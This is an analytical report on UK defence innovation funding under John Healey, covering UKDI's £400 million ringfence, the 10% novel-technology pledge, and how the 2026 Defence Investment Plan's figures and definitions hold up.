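# John Healey on UK Defence Innovation and spending on novel technologies

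## Healey's offices and the plans behind his technology commitments

John Healey is a British Labour politician and, since 20 July 2026, Chancellor of the Exchequer, the minister who controls the UK's public finances. He was Defence Secretary from 5 July 2024 to 11 June 2026, in charge of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), which runs and equips the armed forces. Before that, he had shadowed the role in opposition since 2020.

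Three commitments from Healey's time at the MOD concern new technology. On 1 July 2025 he launched UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), an MOD body that finds, funds and buys new technology quickly. Its budget is ringfenced, so it can be spent only on this work. He took on a pledge to spend at least a tenth of the MOD's equipment procurement budget on "novel technologies", such as uncrewed systems and AI. In September 2025 he published a defence industry strategy that treats military spending as a source of economic growth. These commitments depend on how much money the MOD has. Healey resigned as Defence Secretary because he thought it was getting too little, for which he blamed the Treasury. He became head of the Treasury less than six weeks later.

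### Five documents in fifteen months

On 26 March 2025 Rachel Reeves, Healey's predecessor as Chancellor, delivered the Spring Statement, an update on the public finances between Budgets. A month earlier Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, had promised to raise defence spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2027. Reeves announced an extra £2.2 billion for defence, according to Shephard Media's *UK Chancellor commits £2 billion*, along with the 10% pledge and UKDI's £400 million budget.

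On 2 June 2025 Healey presented the Strategic Defence Review (SDR) to the House of Commons. Its reviewers, who included General Sir Richard Barrons and the former NATO secretary-general Lord Robertson, set a ten-year direction for UK defence. In his speech, which Parallel Parliament (2025) republishes from the official record, Healey described the review as a plan to meet new threats, lead in NATO and learn from the war in Ukraine. The government accepted all 62 recommendations, as the defence minister Luke Pollard told MPs in a debate that appears in Westminster Brief's *Strategic Defence Review* (2026). The question of how to fund them was left to later documents.

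Reeves presented the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, on 11 June 2025. Parallel Parliament carries that speech too. She raised defence spending to 2.6% of GDP by April 2027, including spending on the intelligence agencies. City AM's *Spending Review* put the increase for Healey's department at £11 billion. On 8 September, Healey presented the Defence Industrial Strategy (DIS) to Parliament. It covers the companies that supply the armed forces and how defence spending might strengthen them and raise their exports.

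The Defence Investment Plan (DIP) allocates money to projects for the four financial years to 2029/30. The MOD published it on 30 June 2026, after Healey had left. The Ministry of Defence (2026) describes *The Defence Investment Plan* as a summary of the major investment choices. The plan leaves some money for 2030 to 2035 unallocated so that the forces can respond to new threats and technology. The previous detailed plan was the Equipment Plan of 2023. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, had identified a £16.9 billion gap between the equipment the MOD wanted and the funds it had. So for UKDI's entire first year, and for fifteen months after the 10% pledge, the MOD had no current published plan of what it meant to buy.

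### Why the reviewers wanted more autonomy and AI

An uncrewed system is a vehicle, vessel or aircraft with nobody aboard, though a person may steer it remotely. It is autonomous to the extent that it operates without that person. AI software often makes this possible, for instance by recognising a target in a video feed. Ministers tend not to distinguish between the three terms.

The case for uncrewed and autonomous systems starts from Ukraine. In *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, a press release from the day of the SDR, the MOD stated that drones now kill more people there than traditional artillery does, but gave no source. The reviewers recommended making a shift towards autonomy an immediate priority, with uncrewed and autonomous systems entering the forces in high numbers over the next five years.

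Cost is part of the reasoning. A navy that shoots down cheap drones with expensive missiles may run short of missiles before its enemy runs short of drones, so the reviewers also wanted targeted investment in directed energy weapons, such as lasers, which cost little per shot. The MOD committed more than £4 billion to autonomous systems in this Parliament, including more than £2 billion of new funding, and nearly £1 billion to directed energy.

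The other part is speed, where AI matters most. The DIP includes £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, a network linking the sensors that find targets, the people who decide how to respond and the weapons that can strike. Dan Jarvis, who succeeded Healey as Defence Secretary, told MPs that it would shorten the time from decision to strike. In his statement of 30 June 2026, *Defence Investment Plan*, he also argued that the war in Ukraine had advanced battlefield technology faster than any previous war. If he is right, technology that takes a department many years to buy will often be out of date when it arrives, which is a reason to want a body like UKDI.

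It is disputed how far the lesson applies to the UK. Jarvis warned that "we are not Ukraine", noting that the UK is a nuclear power and a NATO member with forces in the Arctic and the Middle East. He wanted a mix of expensive and cheap equipment. James Cartlidge, the Conservative shadow defence secretary, accepted the case for drones, but in the debate that appears in Westminster Brief's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), he objected that most of the promised drones would enter service in the 2030s. That is late, given that the review called for high numbers within five years. Jarvis replied that he had brought some of the spending forward.

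Healey's own remarks about what AI is for are short and general. In his resignation speech of 16 June, *2026 Personal Statement in the House of Commons*, he described "drones and AI" as new technology that applies the lessons of Ukraine to UK forces. A year earlier, in the UK government release, he had said that the SDR's technology money would get new equipment to frontline troops faster and create jobs. His resignation letter mentions investing in technology that is changing warfare. None of these three statements sets a limit on military AI or mentions human control of it. The DIP, published after he left, promises policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use, and an expert advisory group, according to Dods Political Intelligence.

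### How the MOD's money is divided

The Treasury gives the MOD two main budgets. Day-to-day spending, which officials call RDEL, covers such things as pay, training, fuel and repairs. Capital spending, or CDEL, covers things that last, such as ships, aircraft and buildings. The Ministry of Defence plans to spend these sums:

| £ billion | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
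| Day-to-day (RDEL) | 41.7 | 42.6 | 43.7 | 44.6 | 172.7 |
| Capital (CDEL) | 26.6 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 34.5 | 125.0 |
| Total | 68.3 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 79.1 | 297.7 |

Capital grows much faster, by about 30% in cash between the first year and the last, against 7% for day-to-day spending.

The 10% pledge applies to equipment procurement, the money that buys weapons, vehicles and other kit. This is a smaller sum than capital spending, which also pays for naval bases, housing and other building work. Much of the upkeep of existing equipment counts as day-to-day spending. The MOD's table has no line for equipment procurement, and a tenth of the £26.6 billion would overstate the pledge.

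Ringfenced budgets limit the choices further. Nuclear spending has been ringfenced since 2023, and Jarvis announced £64 billion for submarines, warheads and related work. If that covers four years, like most of the plan's headline sums, nuclear work takes more than a fifth of the MOD's budget.

The percentages of GDP cited in the political argument follow NATO's definition of defence spending, which includes some money outside the MOD's budget. A rise in the percentage therefore does not translate directly into a rise in what the MOD can spend on equipment.

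### The resignation and the £4.7 billion gap

The DIP was due in autumn 2025. Healey said that the work across government to establish what defence needed finished in January 2026, and that money was the obstacle after that. Fortune (2026) noted reports of disagreement between the MOD and the Treasury. Healey received the full financial settlement on Monday 8 June and resigned that Thursday.

In his letter to Starmer, published in full in LabourList's *John Healey resigns as defence secretary* (2026), Healey complained that most of the settlement's extra money came late, although the pressure on the forces was greatest in the first two years. He also objected that it would raise defence spending to only 2.68% of GDP in 2030, when existing plans would already reach 2.6% in 2027. He wanted a fixed date of 2030 for 3%, on the way to the 3.5% that NATO members have promised by 2035. He chose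 2030 partly because Starmer had just warned that Russia could attack NATO as soon as that year. He wrote that under the settlement he was "being forced to make decisions that would reduce the readiness of our Forces", and called Starmer "unable" and the Treasury "unwilling" to find the money.

The letter is less specific about how to pay. Healey referred to "credible ways" of meeting the cost, including work with other countries, but named no scheme and gave no figure. In his Commons speech five days later, he added that not all of the money had to come from cuts elsewhere.

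Others read the resignation differently. Barrons, in Chatham House's *John Healey's resignation highlights profound strategic failure in the UK government's approach* (2026), blamed a lack of government competence that he said was making the country less safe. Tan Dhesi, the Labour chair of the Commons Defence Committee, called it "a grave moment" and repeated the committee's demand for 3% by the end of this Parliament. Pollard, who had been Healey's deputy and stayed in office, gave a narrower account in his *2026 Statement on the Government's Defence Investment Plan*. He told MPs that ministers had agreed on spending more but had argued about how fast and on which capabilities.

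Jarvis published the plan 19 days after Healey resigned. It contained £15 billion more over four years than the Spending Review had provided, and Jarvis said that £1.5 billion of this had come since he took the job. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, equated the £15 billion, or £3.8 billion a year, with about 0.1% of GDP in its *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan* (2026). On that scale, Jarvis's £1.5 billion is a small change, worth about 0.01%. When Cartlidge asked him whether the figure for 2030 was still 2.68%, he said it would be 2.7%, which is 2.68% rounded.

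Healey's target would have cost far more. The IFS estimated that going from 2.7% to 3.5% would take about £25 billion a year in today's terms, so 3% would need roughly £9 billion a year on top of the DIP. Cartlidge told the Commons that the head of the armed forces had asked for £28 billion over the four years. MPs later pressed Lucy Rigby, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, on whether there had been a higher figure than £15 billion. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she replied that the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Defence Secretary had settled on that sum after a long negotiation. The committee's chair did not find it credible that there was no gap.

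Some of the £15 billion was not cash, and some had no source yet. An MOD official told Janes, a defence publisher, that £11.6 billion was new money from the Treasury. The other £3.4 billion came from moving possible costs, such as security guarantees for Ukraine, off the MOD's budget. The Treasury had identified sources for £10.3 billion and left the remaining £4.7 billion for the autumn Budget, according to UK Defence Journal's *Treasury sets out how defence boost is to be funded*. If all £4.7 billion is part of the new cash, only about £6.9 billion of that cash had a known source on the day of publication. This fits the IFS's estimate that cuts to other departments' investment budgets would raise £1.7 billion a year. Most departments gave up 1% of their capital budgets, and transport and energy gave up more.

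Jarvis said that most of the £15 billion increase was day-to-day money, for training and for getting more ships and aircraft ready to use. Little of it can therefore have enlarged the equipment budget to which the 10% technology pledge applies. He also moved a further £1 billion within the plan towards the way "war is waged today".

Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, made Healey Chancellor on 20 July. *Defence stocks jump on Healey, then No 10 hedges* (Young, 2026) reported that defence shares rose on the news but that the new government did not confirm the 3% pledge. In his Budget of 28 October, Healey said that "reprioritisation" in other departments would fill the unfunded £4.7 billion gap, though in June he had argued that cuts elsewhere need not cover everything (Reuters, in Defense News' *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'*, 2026). HSJ's *Treasury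 takes £1bn from health capital for defence* (2026) reported the same day that the health department would lose £1 billion of investment money over four years to help pay for defence.

Healey also set up a taskforce on defence financing, which *Budget 2026* (Lyon, 2026) describes as part of an attempt to attract private investors. Closing the gap secures the £15 billion but makes no progress towards the 3% target. The DIP sets that target for the next Parliament and leaves the funding to the next Spending Review. On 30 June Healey, then a backbencher, asked Jarvis for a "clear, credible funding plan" to reach it. Healey's *Budget 2026 speech* scheduled the Spending Review for 2027, and he will conduct it himself as Chancellor.

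## UK Defence Innovation and its £400 million budget

By 2025 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had several separate teams looking for new technology, spread across its head office, its buying organisation and the military commands. Its *Defence Industrial Strategy* accepted that companies found this system "slow and confusing". Firms the MOD consulted had complained of disconnected funding, slow procurement and no consistent sign of what it wanted to buy. A start-up could win money for a prototype and still see no route to a large order.

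Slow contracts are hardest on small firms. *Same, Same but Different?* (2025), by Pia Hüsch and Linus Terhorst of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reports that projects can take five to six years from bid to delivery. A start-up may go out of business before the first payment arrives, which makes investors wary of companies that depend on military customers.

The government's remedy was a merger. UKDI would "consolidate, cohere and simplify" the existing structures, as Eagle (2025), in *UK Defence Innovation*, told Parliament when she was a defence minister. Four organisations went into it:

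- The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which dates from December 2016, ran competitions for early-stage ideas and gave applicants an adviser. It had funded 1,715 projects by the end of January 2026, according to Pollard (2026), in *Defence*.
- The Defence Innovation Unit was part of the MOD's head office, as techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) records. It is easy to confuse with the US Defense Innovation Unit, which was a model for UKDI.
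- Future Capability Innovation belonged to Defence Equipment & Support, the MOD's main buying organisation. Its Futures Lab supplied engineering concepts with help from outside contractors, according to Molinelli (2025), in *UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) agency is formed, UK Strategic Command renamed*.
- jHub worked for Strategic Command, which runs capabilities that the three services share, and looked for commercial technology that they could use.

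The MOD's own list, in UK Defence Innovation's *A new era for Defence Innovation*, includes "Command Innovation Hubs", whereas jHub is the only such hub techUK names.

### What UKDI is allowed to do

The 1 July 2025 ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025) placed UKDI in the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the MOD that develops, buys and supports equipment. Rupert Pearce, a former venture capitalist and space company chief executive, became National Armaments Director that October, three months after UKDI's launch.

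UKDI is meant to deliver new capability quickly, increase the effect of defence spending on economic growth, give small firms and investors the confidence to develop defence technology, and raise the UK's influence with allies. These aims can conflict. For example, buying from abroad, which UKDI's launch guidance allows, may be the quickest way to get a good drone, but it does little for British firms.

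In return, the Ministry of Defence promised "radical freedoms and independence". UKDI does not have to follow the MOD's standard procurement rules, although procurement law still applies. It may take bigger commercial and technical risks than ordinary programmes. It can also stop or change any project it funds and move the money to a better one, so that weak ideas are dropped early and at little cost.

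Although its budget is ringfenced, UKDI cannot save the money for later years. Pearce told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee in June 2026 that the MOD loses whatever it has not spent by the end of the financial year (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). If UKDI, whose job is to take risks, stops a project in February, it has until the end of March to find another use for the funds.

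For the most urgent problems, the strategy planned a Rapid Innovation Unit (elsewhere the MOD calls it a team) that would adapt technology already on the commercial market. Its intended tools include:

- first-customer funding, where the MOD pays to be a product's first buyer
- loans at below market rates
- equity investments, where the state takes a share of the company
- seed grants for ideas at a very early stage.

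There is little evidence so far that UKDI has used its full set of funding options. When an MP asked which seed grants were planned, Pollard (2025), in *UK Defence Innovation*, replied in general terms about supporting business growth. Loans existed before UKDI, and *Defence Equipment* (Pollard, 2026) puts their total value at £9 million by October 2025. Pollard told MPs that the MOD made four loans worth £3.3 million between July 2024 and April 2026. All four came from funding rounds for 2023-24 and 2024-25, before UKDI existed.

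### From a military problem to a contract

UKDI works with companies through competitions such as Innovation Support to Operations, which opened a new round in late February 2026. In its *Competition Document* (2026), UKDI asked for inexpensive products that firms could manufacture at scale within about twelve months.

The MOD's needs fell into seven "challenge areas", which covered drones, the data links that carry their readings, and autonomous navigation. Companies could discuss an idea with a local UKDI adviser before submitting it online by 12 May. UKDI expected each proposal to cost no more than £350,000 but set a ceiling of £1 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *UK Defence Innovation Competition* (2026).

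UK Defence Innovation's rules excluded complete drones and boats, as well as off-the-shelf products that needed no experimental work. A firm could offer a navigation unit, for instance, but not the aircraft to carry it. Each project also had to reach "technology readiness level 6", which means a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

UKDI planned to give applicants feedback in August and start projects in September, each lasting six months at most. The winners should therefore have working prototypes by about March 2027, a year after the round opened. UKDI "may" then consider them for further development or procurement. It has not committed to buying any, so the winners could still face the gap between prototype and large order that companies had complained about.

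UKDI's pace is respectable but not exceptional. RUSI reported that the US Defense Innovation Unit takes 120 days on average to award a prototype agreement, against a target of 60 to 90. UKDI's timetable allows at least 112 days from the round's deadline to the start of work, or 189 days from its opening. By the end of July UKDI was advertising another set of challenges, including seekers, which guide attack drones to their targets, and sensors for weapons that intercept drones (Maggiani, 2026).

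### What the first year's money bought

The largest sum that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has attributed to UKDI's first year is £142 million for drones and counter-drone weapons. The MOD's *Rapid £140 million boost for drone and counter-drone tech* announced in December 2025 that UKDI "will" invest the money that year. About £30 million of it was for counter-drone technology. The recipients included 20 small British firms, 11 very small ones and two academic institutions, many of them unnamed.

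The MOD gave five examples:

| Project | UKDI funding |
|---|---|
| Excalibur, an uncrewed submarine that uses AI | over £25 million |
| Additional laser weapons | £20 million |
| A drone launched from aircraft | £12 million |
| An uncrewed helicopter for the Royal Navy | £7.5 million |
| Prototype drones to support the Army, for example alongside Apache helicopters | £5 million |

Together these come to about £70 million, half of the total. Nearly all of it is for development and prototypes. Yet in June 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation* (2026) described the same £142 million as money UKDI "has injected" to "scale up production". The change of tense suggests that UKDI had committed the money by then, but it does not show how much companies had received. The word "production" also overstates how advanced the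 projects on the December list were.

The helicopter is the clearest physical result. It appears to be Proteus, which Leonardo designed and built in Yeovil and first flew in January 2026. The Ministry of Defence puts the cost of the whole programme at £60 million, so UKDI contributed about an eighth. Most of the design must also predate UKDI, since the full-size helicopter flew within seven months of UKDI's launch.

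The £142 million is a little over a third of UKDI's £400 million for the year, and the December announcement does not cover the rest. Only a small part seems to have gone through DASA's old competitions, which allocated £8.6 million between July and September 2025, according to UK Defence Innovation's *UKDI funding (previously Defence and Security Accelerator)* (2026). That is less than the £11.7 million that the Defence and Security Accelerator (2025) reported for January to March, before the merger. Quarterly totals depend on which competitions happen to finish, so the drop is weak evidence of a slowdown. Still, small firms that apply through the open competitions are bidding for a small fraction of the ringfence.

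The record is better for start-ups. The Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s *Search for Britain's next defence unicorn kicks off* (28 January 2026) announced a £20 million fund for companies that were at least partly UK-owned and had done little or no business with the department. (A unicorn is a private start-up worth more than $1 billion.) UKDI led the search, whose themes included AI, robotics and precision weapons. ADS Advance's *British defence unicorns awarded new MoD contracts* (2026) reported that less than four months later the MOD had signed contracts with 13 companies, more than half of them new to defence.

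The contracts, for technology such as quantum sensing and autonomous systems, were worth up to £4 million each, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Government backing future British 'defence unicorns' as new contracts awarded*. If the fund stayed at £20 million, the average contract was worth no more than about £1.5 million. The DIP extends the scheme to as much as £100 million over four years. The January announcement describes the fund as coming "alongside" the £400 million, so it may be extra money.

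Some of the MOD's fastest buying has happened outside UKDI. Jim Carter, who runs the commercial side of Pearce's group, told the Lords about Commercial X, a small team that had signed about 940 contracts, taking 54 days on average. He also said that the MOD had bought Skyhammer, an anti-drone system, and put it into use within four weeks in April 2026. He credited neither to UKDI. These cases suggest that the MOD can buy quickly when it relaxes its own rules, but they are poor evidence that it needed a new organisation to do so.

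Ministers had said that UKDI would be fully operational by July 2026. On 30 June the MOD wrote in the DIP that UKDI would reach this point the next day and "continue to mature" afterwards. No public confirmation seems to have followed. UKDI's status would be hard to check, because Pearce told the Lords in mid-June that he did not yet have satisfactory performance measures for his group, and that the system he was introducing usually takes a year or more to become established.

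### The promised increase

The Ministry of Defence's promises about the budget weakened over UKDI's first year. Its *Launch of new body to harness innovative tech* referred to "at least £400 million" a year. In September 2025 the industrial strategy went further, stating that the sum "will increase over future years". By May 2026 Pollard was describing a rise as an "ambition" for once UKDI was established.

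The DIP then set "a ringfenced annual budget of £400m", with a total of £1.6 billion over four years. The plan's spending table gives only the total, but the wording implies the same amount every year, with no cash increase before 2030.

A flat budget of £400 million is a cut after inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, £400 million in 2029/30 will buy about as much as £370 million did in 2025/26. UKDI's share of the MOD's budget also falls, from 0.59% in 2026/27 to 0.51% three years later. The MOD plans to raise its total spending on novel technologies by about half over the same period, so it has chosen to put the growth outside UKDI.

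Funding could still rise after 2030. The MOD plans to spend at least £13 billion on science, innovation and technology from 2030 to 2035, with UKDI as the "focal point". That is about £2.6 billion a year, compared with roughly £1.1 billion a year for UKDI, core science and laboratory buildings up to 2030. But the money depends on future spending reviews. The next review is Healey's, so he could fund the increase that his own strategy promised.

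It is also unclear how much of the original £400 million was new. RUSI raised this question in July 2025, noting that DASA had awarded much less per year. The other merged bodies had budgets too, but the MOD did not give their combined previous spending in its launch documents. Without that figure, nobody outside the department can tell how much of the £400 million was existing funding under a new name.

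### Whether UKDI is a single hub

Hüsch and Terhorst doubted that UKDI would bring everything together. They thought the MOD's description of it as an "umbrella" organisation left room for interpretation, and only DASA was clearly becoming part of it.

They also saw a case against full centralisation. Separate teams waste some money, but they try different ideas with different suppliers, whereas a central body can tie the whole department to one approach. An example in the industrial strategy supports this case. Before UKDI existed, the RAF's own rapid capability team helped to get StormShroud, a drone that protects combat aircraft, ready in 12 months.

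On the other hand, RUSI argued that a large body at the centre of the MOD would be better placed to get procurement rules changed. Its researchers said UKDI was under Strategic Command, but the ministerial statement contradicts this. UKDI is actually in the group responsible for procurement, which strengthens RUSI's argument.

The MOD's answer, in effect, was its strategy's claim that UKDI would unite "all innovation efforts" in the department for the first time. It has done part of this, retiring the DASA name on 2 February 2026 and moving the work to UKDI, but it has also built up other organisations alongside UKDI. Pearce said that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) handles early research, UKDI handles later development and a Defence Investment Unit brings in private capital. There is now also a Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre, although most of the spending UKDI has announced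 is on drones.

The strategy promised UKDI an "empowered CEO" with experience of technology and industry. A week later, in September 2025, Pollard told an MP that the department was still assessing what the job involved (*UK Defence Innovation*, 2025). The senior appointment came only on 28 October 2026, when the MOD named Anthony Reeves as its first Director General Innovation, a different post in charge of UKDI and the three other bodies, according to EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area* (2026). The four bodies together have about 4,800 experts and scientists.

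Reeves fits the original description fairly well. He comes from the consultancy Deloitte, previously worked at Microsoft and served as an infantry officer. Deloitte's *Tony Reeves*, evidently a profile of the same man, lists digital defence and AI strategy as his fields. He sits on the executive committee of Pearce's group, and the DIP makes him the Defence Secretary's main adviser on innovation. That should give UKDI more influence in the department than it had in its first year.

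It also gives UKDI less independence than Healey's strategy described. The strategy gave UKDI the authority to reallocate its own funds, but Reeves will oversee the £1.6 billion, and the DIP refers to an innovation ringfence "managed by the NAD Group". If the single hub now exists, it is the wider organisation that Reeves runs. It remains unclear whether UKDI will get its own chief executive, and whether that person could stop a project without asking Reeves.

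## The pledge to spend 10% of the equipment budget on novel technologies

UKDI controls £400 million a year. The 10% pledge applies to the whole department and, by the MOD's count, amounts to £2.1 billion in 2026/27, about five times as much. The pledge is also harder to check, because the result depends on which projects count as novel and which budget the MOD measures them against.

### Who made the pledge, and when it took effect

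Reeves first made the pledge in the Spring Statement of 26 March 2025. Nine days later, Eagle (2025) restated it in *Technology*, telling MPs that "from next year" the MOD would spend "at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technology". The SDR repeated the figure that June, and ministers have since tended to credit the review with the pledge. Pollard, for example, told MPs that the government had announced the 10% in the SDR.

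The phrase "next year" was ambiguous. The government's financial year starts on 1 April, six days after Reeves spoke, so she could have meant 2025/26 or 2026/27. When an MP asked for a target date in late 2025, less than four months before 2026/27 began, Pollard gave none and wrote that the "pathway to achieving it" was still under consideration. The Ministry of Defence later settled the question in the DIP, which gives 2026/27 as the first year of the pledge.

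### Fifteen months without a definition

The day after the Spring Statement, an MP asked what "novel technology" meant. Eagle's examples were dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, such as uncrewed systems and AI. She added that the list was not exhaustive and that work on a formal definition was under way.

Later that April, another question asked what share of the equipment budget already went on novel technology, and what the share had been in each of the previous five years. Eagle gave no figures. Their absence is at least as serious as the missing definition, because if the MOD was already spending 12%, it could meet the 10% pledge without increasing that share.

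Ministers also changed how they described the commitment. Eagle called it a "ringfence" in April 2025, and Pollard (2025) did the same in *Military Aircraft* that November. However, the MOD calculates the 10% by adding up spending across many separate programmes, whereas UKDI's budget is a single pot of money. By May 2026, the commitment had become an "ambition".

In December 2025 Pollard wrote that the DIP would settle which further technologies to include. Two months later an MP asked whether programmes that predated the Spring Statement would count. Pollard again referred to the coming plan, but he also said the 10% would include "a significant number of existing defence programmes", along with new initiatives such as directed energy weapons, though Eagle had cited these ten months earlier as something the MOD was already funding.

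On 21 May 2026, seven weeks into the first year of the pledge, the MOD had still not finished the definition. Pollard promised that the DIP would contain it.

### What the DIP reports

Less than six weeks later, the Ministry of Defence announced in the DIP that its plans met the target. It gave these figures:

| £ billion | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
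| Uncrewed systems | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Novel weapons | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Cyber | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Space | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Other | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Share of equipment procurement | 12% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

On these numbers, the MOD comfortably meets the 10% pledge, with £11 billion going to novel technology over four years. But the plan lacks the promised definition of novel technology. It lists categories and examples, with no test for deciding whether a project belongs. It also has no figures for earlier years, so it is still unclear whether 12% is an increase.

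"Other" is the largest category in each of the first two years, and the MOD does not explain it. It presumably includes quantum technology, which the department gives as an example of novel technology but does not list in a separate row. It may also include UKDI's budget and core science funding, which together come to £3.7 billion over the four years, against £3.9 billion for "Other", but this is a guess based on the size of the sums. If it is right, much of the "Other" spending is on research and development, not finished equipment for the forces.

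The distinction between the top two rows is also unclear. Spending on uncrewed systems halves over the period, while spending on AI and autonomy more than triples. The MOD is very unlikely to be giving up on drones, so it probably counts the more advanced ones as autonomy.

### How the choice of budget changes the result

The DIP does not state the size of the equipment procurement budget, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. If £2.1 billion is 12%, the budget is about £17.5 billion. The figures for later years imply £20 billion to £22 billion.

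The result would look quite different with another budget, or with a stricter view of what counts:

| Novel technology as a share of | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment procurement (MOD figure) | 12% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Equipment procurement, without "Other" | 7% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| All capital spending | 8% | 8% | 9% | 9% |

Without "Other", the MOD would miss its target in the first two years. If the target were measured against all capital spending, the MOD would miss it every year. As a share of the £11 billion annual "invest" budget that the MOD's reforms gave to the National Armaments Director, spending on novel technologies in the first year would be 19%.

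The same problem affects the best-known technology figure in the plan, "over £5bn" for autonomous systems. That is about £1.25 billion a year, which is 11% of the invest budget, 6% of the equipment budget implied by the MOD's percentages, and 4% of capital spending. UKDI's £400 million is just under 4% of the invest budget and about 2% of the implied equipment budget.

Capital spending is too broad a base for the pledge, and the MOD's percentages also rule out the £11 billion. No official source confirms the right total. The DIP's wording is inconsistent, applying the target to the "Equipment Programme budget" in the text but referring to "Equipment Procurement" in the table.

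These may be different things. The National Audit Office's *Affordability of the MoD's investment plan* describes the MOD's earlier ten-year plan as one to "buy and support" equipment, and support is expensive. Dhesi complained at the Treasury Committee's *Defence spending and finance* (2026) hearing on 8 July that the DIP does not separate the cost of buying equipment from the cost of supporting it. Without that breakdown, MPs cannot reproduce the 12%.

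The share also rises to 16% partly because the implied equipment budget seems to fall by £1–2 billion after peaking in 2027/28, though rounding makes the exact change uncertain. Between that year and 2029/30, spending on novel technologies grows by about 23%, while its share of the budget grows by a third.

### What the money buys

The Ministry of Defence itemises most of the £5 billion for autonomous systems. The largest sums are:

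- at least £1.3 billion for a "hybrid" naval fleet
- £1.1 billion for autonomous minehunting, bought jointly with France
- £400 million for cheap, expendable systems and weapons for the Army, commandos and special forces
- £310 million for Army surveillance drones to replace the Watchkeeper
- £310 million for the Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon
- £300 million towards autonomous jets that would fly with crewed fighters.

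The first two make up almost half of the total, and both show how broadly the label "novel technologies" can be applied. The hybrid fleet will eventually include a class of crewed warships that control the uncrewed ones, and the minehunting money pays for the next phase of an existing programme.

The list also fits awkwardly with the lesson the MOD draws from Ukraine, that "cheap, massed, precise systems now dominate". Only about £610 million is explicitly for low-cost or expendable weapons: the £400 million above and £210 million for one-way attack drones. By contrast, £220 million will buy at most 24 armed drones to operate with Apache helicopters. The money for the autonomous jet is meant to produce a demonstrator by 2030, but there is no date for an operational aircraft.

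Programmes devoted to AI get much less. Taskforce RAID, which the MOD announced in June 2026 to get AI to the forces quickly, has £100 million over four years. It reports directly to the head of the armed forces and works in sprints of six to nine months. Its four tasks are to automate military planning, coordinate swarms of drones, combine intelligence from different sources, and track radio and other electromagnetic signals where the enemy is jamming them. The taskforce's first project partner is Rowden, a British engineering company, according to techUK's *DefTech and the DIP*.

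Another £100 million goes to Project FRONTIER, an older programme that builds AI tools to support decisions, and to related work. Part of the aim is to prepare for "Transformational AI", a term the MOD does not explain. A further £80 million goes to software for Army commanders and £20 million to analysing underwater surveillance data. These four items total £300 million, about 8% of the "AI and autonomy" row and 0.1% of the MOD's budget.

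The Ministry of Defence (MOD) argues that most of its AI spending is inside larger programmes, such as the £1.8 billion Digital Targeting Web. That is reasonable, since a drone that recognises targets needs AI even if AI is not listed in its budget line. But the Digital Targeting Web programme also funds a secret cloud computing service and more resilient positioning and timing data. The MOD does not report the AI spending separately, so no figure for total military AI spending is available. It also does not say how much of the programme counts towards the 10%.

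Browning (2026) reports in *Defence takes focus in UK Budget's £400m drone commitment* that Healey restated the £5 billion in his October Budget, with £400 million for Army drones and a new MOD-led unit to ease drone regulation. The £400 million matches the DIP's sum for expendable systems, so it may well be the same money.

### Progress since the plan

The percentages in the DIP are forecasts. Its notes describe the figures as "indicative" and say that the MOD may defer, change or cancel programmes. In May, Pollard had promised regular reviews of spending data, clear targets and public reporting. There will be no full-year result to judge until the first annual update on the plan, which is due by July 2027, after the first year of the pledge has ended.

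Rigby told the Treasury Committee that the final plan had £600 million more for new types of capability, particularly autonomous ones, than the version Healey had resigned over. The extra money probably did not determine whether the MOD met its target. If all £600 million counts as novel and is spread evenly across the years, the first year would still have come to about 11% without it.

MPs have obtained little more detail. When the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said that the DIP had less financial information than the old equipment plans, Pollard replied that this was deliberate. He said that the MOD had listed individual capabilities but did not want much of the underlying detail in public. Although secrecy is a fair reason to withhold the cost of a particular weapon, it is a poor reason to withhold a definition or the total that the 12% refers to.

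The National Audit Office's *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan*, published by late November 2026, examines how the government put the plan together. According to Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn*, the auditors found that the plan lacked detail after 2030 and warned of a "bow wave" of spending pressure. This happens when a department postpones costs until they arrive together. The MOD's figures for novel technology also stop in 2029/30, so no published plan covers what would happen to new projects if those postponed costs arrived.

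### Whether a spending floor helps

The main argument for a spending floor is that new technology tends to lose out to older programmes. A submarine or fighter has contracts, a workforce and a service that depends on it. When one runs over budget, it is easier to cut a drone project that has none of these. This is a real risk at the MOD, where 47 of 49 major projects were late or over budget when Labour took office, according to Jarvis's foreword to the DIP. The department justified a separate £500 million ringfence for modernisation on similar grounds, saying it had a history of dropping such work for more immediate priorities.

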